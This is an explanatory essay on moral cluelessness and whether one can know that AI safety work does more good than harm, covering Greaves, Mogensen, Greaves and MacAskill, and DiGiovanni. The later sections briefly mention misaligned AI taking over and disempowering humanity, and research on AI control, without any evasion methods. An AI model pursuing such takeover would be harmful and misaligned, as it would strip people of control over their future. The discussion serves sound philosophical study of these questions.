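# Cluelessness about long-run effects and the choice of AI safety work

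## What does it mean to be clueless about an action's long-run effects?

In moral philosophy, cluelessness is the inability to tell which of two actions would do more good once all their effects count, including effects centuries away. The problem affects anyone who chooses work in order to do good. For example, a software engineer might have to choose between joining a team working on AI safety, which aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and staying in an ordinary job while giving part of the salary to charity. The safety job might help avert a catastrophe, but it might also help the employer build powerful systems sooner, before anyone knows how to control them. Either effect could outweigh everything else the engineer does in a lifetime, and most of it would occur after the engineer's death.

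In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves separated a form of ignorance about long-run effects that she considers harmless from one that she thinks may be serious. Most later writers have either kept her distinction or attacked it.

### Expected value and credences

The usual way to act under uncertainty is to choose the action with the highest expected value. An action's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. These probabilities are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0 and 1.

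The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a standard example. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a full cure has a value of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. The doctor should therefore prescribe A, despite knowing that one of the other two would turn out better.

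A person can have no idea which act will turn out best and still know what to do. So if cluelessness is a real problem, it must be worse than not knowing how things will turn out.

### Lenman's objection and the simple case

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that it is worse. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the consequences of an act alone determine whether it is right. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, reconstructs the argument from three premises: nobody can tell how anything we do will turn out in the long run, these long-run effects determine what consequentialism requires of us, and an adequate moral theory must be able to guide action. Chappell illustrates the first premise with a case adapted from Lenman, in which a doctor centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.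 Greaves thinks the worry extends well beyond consequentialism, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

Greaves argues that even ordinary acts have large remote effects, using the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then continue their journeys slightly later, which delays or advances other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and the child's descendants do then follows in part from the decision to help. The number of altered lives grows with each generation, whereas G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart had supposed that an act's effects die away like ripples on a pond.

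The good and bad effects do not cancel out, which a random walk helps explain. Suppose a walker tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to go left or right. The average final position of many such walkers is the starting point, but their average distance from it grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 8 steps after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000. If each remote effect adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value independently of the others, the total behaves in the same way. It will almost surely end up far from zero, and far larger than the good of one safe crossing. Greaves accepts that, as a consequence, nobody can justifiably be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will in fact turn out better than walking past.

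Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is even a fact about what would have happened if you had acted differently. Suppose you helped the old lady instead of going to the pub. The words "if you had gone to the pub" do not specify the millisecond at which you would have walked in, and that millisecond might determine whether the next generations contained saints or monsters. If Hájek is right, comparing actual outcomes fails for a deeper reason than ignorance, which makes it more pressing to ask whether expected value fares any better.

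For the old lady it does. Any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century has a mirror image, just as plausible, in which walking past has that result. Call the two possible futures E₁ and E₂, with values V(E₁) and V(E₂), and let q be your credence that helping brings E₁ and walking past brings E₂. By symmetry, q is also your credence in the reverse. The contribution of this pair to the difference in expected value between the two acts is

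q[V(E₁) − V(E₂)] + q[V(E₂) − V(E₁)] = 0.

The same holds for every such pair, so only the foreseeable effects remain, and they favour helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, meaning that we don't know the remote effects, but every reason to expect an effect from one act applies equally to the alternative.

The calculation needs a principle of indifference, a rule that we should give equal credence to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects such rules, and they do lead to contradictions when applied without restriction. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. Its cover is either red or not red, which suggests a credence of 1/2 in red. It is also either red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour, which suggests 1/5. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. She argues that some restricted version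 must be true, because otherwise we could not explain why a credence of 1/2 is right for a coin when we know only that it has two sides, or make sense of medical statistics, which usually start from a "flat" prior. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restriction, and that she relies on intuition in judging that the principle applies to the road case. Her intuition seems sound, because without it we could not criticise someone who was 90% confident, for no reason, that crossing roads with old ladies prevents dictators.

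Consequentialists can also resist Lenman's argument without an indifference principle. Slater (*The Journal of Ethics*, 2026) discusses the option of accepting widespread ignorance and denying that it counts against the truth of consequentialism. That may well protect the theory, but it doesn't help the engineer decide whether to accept the job offer.

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves thinks the symmetry breaks down in other cases, and she gives three conditions for them:

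1. Some considerations suggest that the first act has a systematic tendency to produce much better remote consequences than the second.
2. Other considerations suggest that the second act has such a tendency.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of considerations against each other.

She calls this complex cluelessness. Its conditions concern reasons a person has already noticed. Unawareness, or not having thought of some of the consequences that matter, is a further difficulty.

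Greaves's main example comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them gave to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bed nets. In slides for a talk on the paper, Greaves uses a figure of $3,000 to save the life of one child under five, or about $50 for each year of healthy life. That implies about sixty years of healthy life for the child, which is an excellent bargain if those years are what matters most.

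But saving a child also changes the size of the population. It adds one person for perhaps sixty years, and that person will probably have children. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents choose to have, in ways that are hard to estimate. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Some think the world is overpopulated, in which case the harm from adding people could exceed the benefit to the child. When foreigners pay for front-line health services, governments may provide less, and citizens may demand less of their governments. According to the slides, saving lives may change levels of wealth and, through them, the risk of human extinction. Greaves thinks that these effects together almost certainly outweigh the child's sixty years of life, and that we do not know whether they are good or bad, even in expectation.

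The case that the world has too many people rests on different evidence from the case that it has too few. The two cases are therefore not symmetrical, and the lack of a resolution alone doesn't justify giving them equal credence.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, thinks the bed-net worry can be answered. Child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen since the population pessimists of the mid-twentieth century made their forecasts, and the catastrophes they predicted have not happened. Local side effects can be studied. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined four (insecticide resistance, damage to local markets for nets, unequal treatment within communities, and the diversion of skilled workers) and concluded that none was likely to outweigh the benefits. This is a good answer to someone who fears that bed nets do harm within a few decades. It is much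 less effective against Greaves's version of the worry, which is about the sum of the effects over all time, because no record of past distributions covers that. Chappell argues that the burden is on the sceptic, and that the estimate of "one life saved" stands until someone shows how to revise it, but concedes that a systematic effect of unknown direction is harder to ignore than a random one.

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails because the simple ones raise the same problem. The old lady may tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger, and children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable. Some may become effective altruists and pay for bed nets. Helping her then raises the same questions about population as paying for bed nets, and no equally plausible story links walking past her to the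 same effects.

Friederich agrees that Greaves's test for simple cases is too strict, since helping the old lady plainly raises the chance of befriending her. Friederich proposes calling a case simple when we have no reason to think that either act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be *substantially* better. To help recognise such cases, Friederich distinguishes fragile effects from robust ones. Flicking a switch lights a lamp in almost any circumstances, whereas helping someone across a road leads to the birth of one particular child only if countless other details fall into place. Simple cluelessness typically concerns fragile effects like the child's birth, and complex cluelessness concerns more robust ones. The proposal handles the friendship example, but it is less clear that it handles Yim's grandchildren example, because a faint but systematic influence on something very large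 can be substantial in expected value. For example, raising the probability of saving a billion lives by one in a million is worth a thousand lives. If Yim is right, complex cluelessness affects more of our choices, but the engineer's choice already met the three conditions.

### Imprecise credences

Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in the engineer's position should not have a single precise credence. Precise numbers can look absurd for such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a rise of more than four degrees in global temperature by 2080. If your credence in that is 0.75, why not 0.75001? With imprecise credences, a set of probability functions, called a representor, represents a person's state of belief. One can picture it as a committee in which each member has precise opinions and no chair can overrule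 the others.

Each committee member can calculate expected values, but in a case of complex cluelessness the members disagree about which act is best. Greaves compares three criteria for what a person may do in such a case.

- On the liberal criterion, an act is permissible unless some single alternative has higher expected value on every function in the representor. (Others call this the maximality rule, and Andreas Mogensen later built a challenge to effective altruism on it.)
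- On the restrictive criterion, an act is permissible only if no alternative beats it on any function.
- On the supervaluational criterion, an act is definitely permissible if it is best on every function and definitely impermissible if it is best on none. In between, there is no fact of the matter.

Suppose the engineer has three options and a representor with only two probability functions, one that assigns a high probability to safety work inside AI companies doing good and one that assigns a low probability. The numbers are invented.

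| Option | Expected value, hopeful | Expected value, gloomy | Liberal | Restrictive | Supervaluational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safety job | 10 | −10 | permissible | impermissible | indeterminate |
| Campaign against the company | −10 | 10 | permissible | impermissible | indeterminate |
| Stay put and donate | 1 | 1 | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |

(Add a third function halfway between the two, and staying put comes out best on that one, so its status becomes indeterminate as well.)

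Greaves judges the criteria by whether they explain the discomfort that people feel in these situations. The liberal criterion makes every option permissible, so the engineer may pick one arbitrarily. But Buridan's ass, the donkey in the story that starved between two equally good bales of hay, could also pick arbitrarily, and we think it was silly to agonise. The restrictive criterion makes every option wrong, but the options still all have the same status and none of them need involve anything abhorrent, so the engineer might as well pick arbitrarily here too. Under the supervaluational criterion, the engineer wants to do what is permissible and has to do something definite, but the facts about permissibility are indefinite. Nor can the engineer reason that the options are all on a par, since "indeterminate" is arguably not a moral status alongside permitted, required and forbidden. Greaves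 therefore finds the supervaluational criterion the most promising of the three.

The comparison with the ass may be a little unfair to the liberal criterion. A little extra hay on one side would settle the ass's choice, but a signing bonus for the safety job would not settle the engineer's. The liberal criterion is consistent with this, since all three options remain permissible if we add 0.1 to both of the job's figures in the table. It therefore distinguishes cluelessness from a tie, even if it does not account for the unease. Greaves prefers the supervaluational criterion because it fits a feeling, and she does not suggest that it gives better advice. In the engineer's case, it does not settle whether to take the job or join the campaign.

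Greaves also leaves open that this whole apparatus is unnecessary. A sceptic can say that rational people always have precise credences. The engineer should then somehow settle on a number and maximise expected value, and has no rational ground for discomfort after that. Greaves says this may in the end be the correct response. Let c be the engineer's credence that the hopeful view is right. On the invented figures, the job has an expected value of 20c − 10, the campaign has 10 − 20c, and staying put has 1. The engineer should campaign at c = 0.44, stay put at 0.50, and take the job at 0.56. Two people with the same evidence could hold different credences from this list without an obvious mistake, and so make different career choices.

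Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, calls the reply "too glib" for this sort of reason, though he does not favour imprecise credences either. He thinks a deeper problem would remain even if we were certain that credences should be precise. He describes it in terms of fragility, which is roughly how far a credence would move with more evidence or thought. That seems to describe the engineer's problem well, since her credence of 0.50 could be 0.56 after one persuasive conversation.

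### The same structure in ordinary choices

Greaves ends with a doubt about her own account. Her three conditions hold for a wide range of decisions, including a government's decision to go to war or raise taxes and a person's decision to have children, give up caffeine or accept a particular job. In each case there are good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Yet most people use their judgement, accept that it is partly arbitrary, and decide. If every such decision paralysed someone, we would attribute that to a psychological problem rather than to philosophical insight.

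She suggests that the paralysis some altruists feel may be equally misplaced. Alternatively, the three conditions may fail to capture what troubles these altruists, in which case cluelessness needs a different account. The slides add that if the everyday cases raise no deep problem, the liberal or the restrictive criterion may be good enough for those cases after all.

The engineer's decision belongs to both groups, since it is a choice of job and also an attempt to do good. Someone who takes a post because the work is interesting and the pay is decent has reasons that don't depend on the far future. An impartial altruist, who aims to do the most good and counts everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live, may prefer the job for that aim alone, and would have no basis for choosing it if cluelessness undermined that reason. Greaves makes a related point about donors, who find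 cluelessness especially galling because they made their sacrifice solely to do good.

Greaves describes the second half of the 2016 paper as much more tentative than the first and says that she means to raise a problem more than to solve one. She does not argue in the paper that cluelessness favours work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of the future's value. She made that argument later, in talks and interviews.

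## Does cluelessness favour work aimed at existential risk?

Greaves thinks the engineer cannot escape the problem by staying put and paying for bed nets, even though they do a known amount of good. She explained why in two interviews, which also contain most of the parts of an argument that cluelessness should push altruists towards work on existential risk. She did not combine those parts into an argument when she discussed cluelessness there, so we need to distinguish what she said from what can be inferred from it.

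### Greaves's two interviews

*Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is a conversation published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Greaves said that a donor's choice should depend almost entirely on a best guess about the effects that charity evaluations leave unmeasured. She nevertheless said that she follows the recommendations of GiveWell, whose estimates concentrate on the measured effects. She thought a donor could defend doing so by judging that most of the important long-run effects of bed nets come from the lives they save, not from side effects, and that saving lives is good in the long run as well as the short. A donor who thinks the world is overpopulated cannot make the second judgement and, if anything, should look for the charity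 that saves the fewest lives.

Greaves also became less confident in comparing different causes. She used to think she could compare bed nets with an animal charity by deciding how one human life trades off against a year of a cow's suffering. She gave that up because the number of lives saved is at best a proxy for a long-run total, and she does not know how to convert one into the other.

Greaves also discussed extinction elsewhere in the interview, for reasons that don't rely on cluelessness. She said that someone who wants to be sure of making a difference should avoid working on preventing extinction, since one person's contribution will almost certainly not determine whether it happens, whereas someone especially keen to avoid terrible outcomes for the world should favour that work. She was also trying to develop a rigorous version of the common claim that anyone who cares about the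 long run should work on preventing extinction.

In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Arden Koehler suggested that cluelessness counts against longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future should largely decide what we do. Greaves disagreed, but she did not claim that cluelessness supports longtermism either. She said that thinking about cluelessness should make people less confident in longtermism, and also less confident that we should concentrate on the short term. The problem applies to bed nets too. She doubted that caring only about oneself or one's family would avoid it, since even a student choosing a university has much the same difficulty predicting how the choice will affect their later life.

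Koehler then asked whether the near term was at least safer from cluelessness, given that uncertainty grows the further ahead one looks. Greaves agreed that it generally does, but said that longtermists look for cases where the uncertainty stops growing after some point. Koehler asked whether she meant lock-in scenarios, in which the world enters a state that then lasts. Greaves replied, "Yeah. Whether based on extinction or otherwise."

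That is as close as she came to saying that cluelessness is a reason to work on existential risk. She offered it as a defence of longtermism against an objection, which is a weaker claim. She was also unsure whether cluelessness favours actions that look good on a wide range of assumptions, which she called plausible but "very non-obvious".

### From the long run to existential risk

An argument for targeted work built on her remarks would go like this:

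1. The long-run effects of our important options, bed nets included, outweigh the short-run ones.
2. If you choose an option for its short-run benefits, its long-run effects are by-products, and you have no clear reason to expect them to be good on balance.
3. Some options aim directly at a long-run effect that would last, such as preventing extinction or influencing the values of a powerful AI system.
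4. An effect that people are trying to bring about is more likely to result than its opposite, so these options are the better bet.

Greaves (2019), in *The Case for Longtermism*, used a simple model that shows why it matters for the effect to last. Suppose the near future covers *t* years and the whole future *T* years. One action makes the world better than another would by an average of D₁ per year in the near future and D₂ per year after that. The total difference between them is

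*t*D₁ + (*T* − *t*)D₂.

Greaves supposes that the near future lasts 1,000 years and the whole future lasts a million years. The second term then determines which action is better, unless D₂ is less than about a thousandth the size of D₁.

The expected effects of many actions may well fade so quickly that the near-term effects dominate. Greaves calls this the washing-out hypothesis and considers it the most serious objection to longtermism. She accepts it for trivial choices, such as whether to click one's fingers, and says it is why, on some days, she doesn't believe in longtermism. The effects of extinction would not fade, because extinction is permanent. The values of an AI system might also persist, if the system were powerful enough to keep them in force.

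Work on AI has a further advantage for anyone unsure whether a long human future is worth having. Kruus, in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argues that we seem to be largely or even completely ignorant of whether the long-term future has positive value. If so, extinction is much less obviously bad. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, point out that in the AI scenarios they consider, civilisation continues whichever outcome occurs. Work on AI can therefore aim to make that civilisation better, whether or not it would otherwise have positive value.

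Step 4 is the weak step, because the engineer's safety job aims at a lasting good, but any harm it might do would last just as long. Targeting the far future addresses the worry that effects wash out over time, but it addresses cluelessness only if we can tell whether our efforts will make that future better or worse.

### Greaves and MacAskill's replies

Greaves and William MacAskill think we can. They defend a strong form of longtermism, on which impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. They apply it to Adam, a young graduate much like the engineer, who can train as a development economist or an AI safety researcher, and conclude that AI safety seems better in expectation. Their paper is the first chapter after the introduction in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025).

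The 2021 version of "The Case for Strong Longtermism" answers five objections from cluelessness. Simple cluelessness is the easiest to answer, because someone who funds AI safety is relying on the chance that the work will make AI safer, not on accidental effects such as who gets born. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge severe uncertainties but say it would be too pessimistic to insist that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

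Their second objection concerns unawareness. Medieval donors who wanted to improve the far future might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never have thought of supporting science. We are probably missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a person can include a catch-all possibility in the calculation ("all the other possibilities I haven't thought of") and still rationally assess the options that have come to mind. This defends the medieval donors against a charge of irrationality, but they would still have paid for the violence, so the reply is less comforting to someone who wants the future to go well.

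The objection from arbitrariness is that so little evidence constrains the probabilities that the case for longtermism merely reports its authors' opinions. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this. They respond by asking how gloomy the numbers would have to be for bed nets to win. Suppose we expect only 10¹⁴ future people, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and think that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 0.001% of that risk. The spending then saves

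10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives,

or 0.001 lives per $100. Bed nets, at about $4,000 a life, save 0.025 lives per $100. They consider this combination of numbers unreasonable. The expected number of people alone is hard to keep so low, because a credence of just 0.01% that humanity settles the Milky Way adds at least 10³² to it.

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill answer the objection from imprecise credences in the same way. They don't think any reasonable representor (the set of probability functions that represents a person's imprecise credences) contains a function on which AI safety work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. They concede that this is less clear than the claim that no reasonable precise credence function gives such a low figure.

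The last objection appeals to ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known odds. They consider this preference irrational, and add that altruists who have it should worry about ambiguity in how the world will go, not in the difference their own actions make. The risk of extinction is already highly ambiguous, and they see no reason to think that working to reduce it adds ambiguity.

The calculation doesn't address the engineer's main worry. It multiplies a number of people, a probability and the fraction of risk removed, so the result is positive, however small, as long as the spending removes some risk. If the same billion dollars instead raised the risk by 0.001% of its current level, the result would be −0.001 lives per $100. The loss would be greater with a larger future, reaching 10 lives per $100 with 10¹⁸ expected people.

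So the case rests on their earlier remark that AI safety work is more likely to succeed than to backfire. That is a sensible reply to someone who insists on even odds. But a defender of imprecise credences needs only one reasonable probability function on which backfiring is likely enough to make the work's expected value negative.

### Mogensen's challenge

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, shows how much can follow from one such function by comparing two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation provides bed nets, which GiveWell estimated in 2018 could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Effective altruists find it obvious that the Against Malaria Foundation is the better choice.

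Mogensen begins with evidence. What we know about the remote effects of bed nets is so incomplete and equivocal, he thinks, that a rational person may need a representor. He then argues that the maximality rule is a plausible way to choose with one. (This is Greaves's liberal criterion, which rules out an act only if some single alternative beats it on every function.)

Next he argues that long-run effects account for almost all the difference in expected value between the two donations. He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Fewer deaths from malaria would presumably change that risk a little, through the environment or the pace of invention, but nobody knows in which direction. If the evidence cannot rule out that bed nets make extinction very slightly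 more likely, at least one function in the representor will favour Make-A-Wish. An impartial altruist who follows the maximality rule therefore need not prefer the bed nets to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse.

Mogensen admits he cannot prove that a rational person's credences must spread so widely. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how imprecise credences should follow from evidence, so he appeals to intuition and puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. His conclusion also concerns a choice between two charities, and adding a third can change what the rule permits. He conjectures that the result would hold for GiveWell's other top charities.

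He extends the challenge, more briefly, to people who try to improve the far future directly, such as by reducing the dangers of AI and synthetic biology. He says there is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims, and that none is coming, because nobody can observe the results over the relevant timescales. That leaves intuitive conjecture, which has a poor record in fields where people can check it. He therefore expects that the maximality rule will not require altruists to do such work. It may still permit them to, and his argument gives the engineer no reason to refuse the job.

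Mogensen published the paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021. In its abstract, as in the 2019 draft, he concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that takes a long-term view, does justice to our uncertainty and supports the usual priorities of effective altruism. Yet in the draft he says he is inclined to believe that those priorities are correct, and he compares himself to a philosopher who can't answer a sceptical argument but still believes what it challenges. He acknowledges that readers who already doubted effective altruism will not share this inclination.

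### The maximality rule and its rivals

One could resist the challenge by choosing a different rule, such as the one Mogensen calls the liberal rule (confusingly, given Greaves's terminology). It permits an act only if the act is best on at least one function in the representor. The engineer's three options show how this differs from the maximality rule. If the representor contains only the hopeful and the gloomy function, staying put is not best on either, so the liberal rule forbids it. The maximality rule permits it because neither the job nor the campaign beats it on both. This seems to count against the maximality rule, which can permit an act that no member of the committee would choose.

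The liberal rule might also rule out giving to Make-A-Wish instead of buying bed nets. Suppose a function favours Make-A-Wish because it treats population growth as harmful. Paying for family planning would presumably do better on that function, and if something similar holds for every other function, Make-A-Wish is never best. Mogensen doubts that we can rely on this, since the family planning programmes would need to work and have no bad side effects.

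He prefers the maximality rule partly because of a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference maximises expected value only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if black is more likely. No single probability function supports both, so the liberal rule excludes the combination, but the maximality rule allows it. The puzzle supports the maximality rule only if such preferences are rational, which Greaves and MacAskill deny.

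Under a third rule, Γ-maxmin, you choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. The engineer would therefore stay put, because the lowest expected value of staying is 1, compared with −10 for each of the other options. Mogensen objects that rationality surely doesn't require acting as if the worst estimate were correct. The rule can also require people to pay to avoid free information.

But Γ-maxmin does better than the maximality rule on a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. Someone offers you two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other, and you know in advance that you will be offered both. Bet A pays $15 if H is false and costs you $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if H is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. If *p* is the probability of H, the expected value of A alone is 15 − 25*p* dollars, and that of B alone is 25*p* − 10.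 Suppose your representor runs from *p* = 0.1 to *p* = 0.8. A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and B between −$7.50 and $10. The maximality rule lets you decline both bets in turn and forgo a guaranteed $5. A person who follows Γ-maxmin and reasons backwards from the second bet will take both.

A defender of the maximality rule can call the person who declines both bets irrational only by denying that a sequence of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is. This seems a tolerable drawback, since anyone who compares whole plans can see that taking both bets is better than declining both on every function. Elga's case also doesn't overturn Mogensen's claim, which is only that we can't rule out the maximality rule because each rival he considers has problems at least as bad.

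### Which range does the evidence support?

To see how the rule applies to a project aimed at existential risk, suppose that the project produces +1 unit of value if it works and −1 if it backfires, and that doing nothing produces 0. If *p* is the probability that the project works, its expected value is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

| Range of *p* | Expected value | Verdict of the maximality rule |
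|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.7 | −0.2 to +0.4 | no preference between the project and doing nothing |
| 0.55 to 0.8 | +0.1 to +0.6 | the project wins |

The two ranges are almost equally wide, but the verdicts depend on whether a range extends below 0.5. They would be the same even if the outcomes were worth plus or minus a trillion lives, so the size of the future cannot settle the matter for anyone who is unsure whether the project helps or harms.

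The example also qualifies Greaves's claim in the 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours that cluelessness increases the spread and does not predictably subtract from value. For someone with precise credences, a wider spread of outcomes around the same average leaves the expected value unchanged. But under the maximality rule, a wider spread of *probability functions* can remove the preference altogether.

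*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether we need to think in ranges of probabilities. On this view, people face ordinary hard questions that others may reasonably answer differently. The engineer's choice would then depend, as with any precise credence, on which of several reasonable numbers they adopt.

For those who accept ranges, Greaves and MacAskill in effect place AI safety in the second row of the table, while Mogensen suspects that it belongs in the first. Neither side argues the point at length. Greaves and MacAskill presume that people who try to make AI safer are more likely to succeed than to make it less safe. This is fair, but it doesn't apply to bed nets, whose effect on extinction is a by-product. Mogensen gives specific ways in which bed nets might do long-run harm, but for far-future work he mentions only the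 absence of good evidence. That absence is a reason to widen the range, but extending it below 0.5 requires a positive reason to think that safety work could do more harm than good, such as the engineer's fear of helping the employer build powerful systems sooner.

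## Can anyone know that a piece of AI safety work does more good than harm?

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks nobody can know that a piece of AI safety work does more good than harm. In a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, he argued that we know too little about the consequences of our actions to rank any two actions by how much good they do overall. Unlike Mogensen, he also gives specific reasons to think that work on the far future might backfire.

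Few people had publicly replied to the sequence by June 2026, when Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, offered cash prizes for the best replies. Much of the debate below dates from that summer.

### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, reduces the sequence to three premises:

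1. To justify preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, you must argue that it has higher expected value, broadly construed. That is, you must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences of both actions, would rank it higher. It isn't enough that the action looks good by some rule of thumb.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no argument for expecting your idealised self to rank either action higher, or to rank them equal. You should not assign precise expected values, and you should not always force yourself to make a best guess.
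3. Our understanding of any two actions is in fact that coarse, and neither formal models nor informal arguments settle the comparison.

He concludes that impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other.

We think about the future coarsely, in broad categories such as "a misaligned AI takes over" (a misaligned AI has goals its makers did not intend). DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, notes that this category includes both a future in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. We have to value the whole category without knowing how to weight the futures inside it. Other possibilities have not occurred to anyone, and those that have may be a biased sample. People who like to act may notice reasons for acting more readily than reasons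 against, and members of a small community hear the same considerations from one another.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown effects cancel out, because discovering a new consideration should change our estimate of those still undiscovered, and we can't tell by how much or in which direction.

The conclusion leaves other reasons for acting untouched, such as honesty and compassion. It also doesn't apply to everyday aims, because we understand how small problems work and have solved many like them. DiGiovanni finds it plausible that people with far more evidence and better concepts could compare some actions, though he expects such evidence and concepts to be very hard to get. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* therefore argues against a slightly stronger view than his, that nobody can realistically form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigate.

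### Early warnings about AI

Long before the current AI companies existed, a few people warned that advanced AI might destroy humanity. Their warnings helped create the field that the engineer is thinking of joining. The warnings may also have persuaded some listeners that AI was the most important thing anyone could build, and so helped start the race they were about. DiGiovanni counts this among several cases where a plan that looked good later looked doubtful, and he infers that our present plans will probably surprise us in similar ways.

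Ben West, a regular contributor to the forum, challenged that inference in *AMA* (2026), a question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni. West wanted a clear case in which people's estimates moved from a narrow range on one side of zero to a narrow range on the other after they learned of a new consideration. West didn't count the early warnings as such a case, guessing that most people involved had ranges that comfortably included zero.

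DiGiovanni answered that this sets the bar too high, because a verdict of "good in expectation" was not robust if a wide range centred on a good result becomes a wide range centred on a bad one. His best candidate for a reversal that meets West's standard comes from animal welfare. Persuading people to eat less beef looks good until one considers that they may eat chicken instead, and producing the same amount of meat from chickens takes many more animals.

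West was not persuaded, because people had known about both problems for years. Brian Tomasik wrote about the replacement of large animals by small ones in 2007. In 2011, Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to something harmful. At a conference in 2015, someone told West that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early source of the warnings, was doing net harm for this reason. So people had the right hypothesis but misjudged its importance. DiGiovanni replied that they gave it too little weight because they had it only in a crude form, without the specific causal pathways.

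West seems right that, over the last fifteen years, people more often weighed known considerations badly than overlooked considerations entirely. This matters because ordinary probabilities can represent a known risk, even one that is hard to estimate. Nobody has established that the warnings did net harm either, so at most a hopeful verdict on them has become an unsure one. But the effects of the engineer's work extend over centuries, and fifteen years is a short record. Another participant in the session gave the example of gunpowder, since the alchemists who discovered it while looking for eternal life could hardly have assigned a sensible probability to modern warfare.

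The AI researcher Richard Ngo is more hopeful about such difficulties. He argues that people's limited minds also leave them without precise models and cause them to overlook things in ordinary decisions, and presumably we aren't clueless about those. One questioner in *AMA* took Ngo to mean that we are clueless only because we have not yet developed the right theory, and asked what would happen if we had a good theory of "movements trying to shape transformative technologies". Past mistakes would then be useful data about which kinds of campaign tend to backfire and how.

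DiGiovanni suspects we would still be clueless. Even if AI greatly improves our forecasts, success in predicting the next few years may not carry over to the far future. A theory that captured all the relevant mechanisms would also be enormously complex, and he admits he finds it hard to imagine what it would look like. Ngo's approach could still help the engineer find out whether safety teams have slowed their employers down or made them more confident. Knowing this would narrow one part of the range, but it wouldn't settle whether the total effect is good or bad.

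### Safety research inside AI companies

DiGiovanni's worked example is close to the engineer's own decision. It concerns research on AI control, meaning methods to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals are bad. He supposes that the long-run future depends mainly on whose values become permanent: those of AI systems that have disempowered humanity, those of relatively benevolent humans, those of relatively malevolent humans, or some other possibility. If the research changes the probabilities of these four outcomes by Δp₁ to Δp₄, and the outcomes have values V₁ to V₄, then the research is worth

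Δp₁V₁ + Δp₂V₂ + Δp₃V₃ + Δp₄V₄.

DiGiovanni guesses that control research changes the probability of the first outcome by between −0.02 and +0.01, and that of the benevolent outcome by between −0.005 and +0.01. If, for simplicity, the benevolent outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, the research is worth between −0.005 and +0.01, so we cannot say whether it is better than doing nothing. He says that he made the figures up and that this is the point, since we have no reason to choose narrower ranges.

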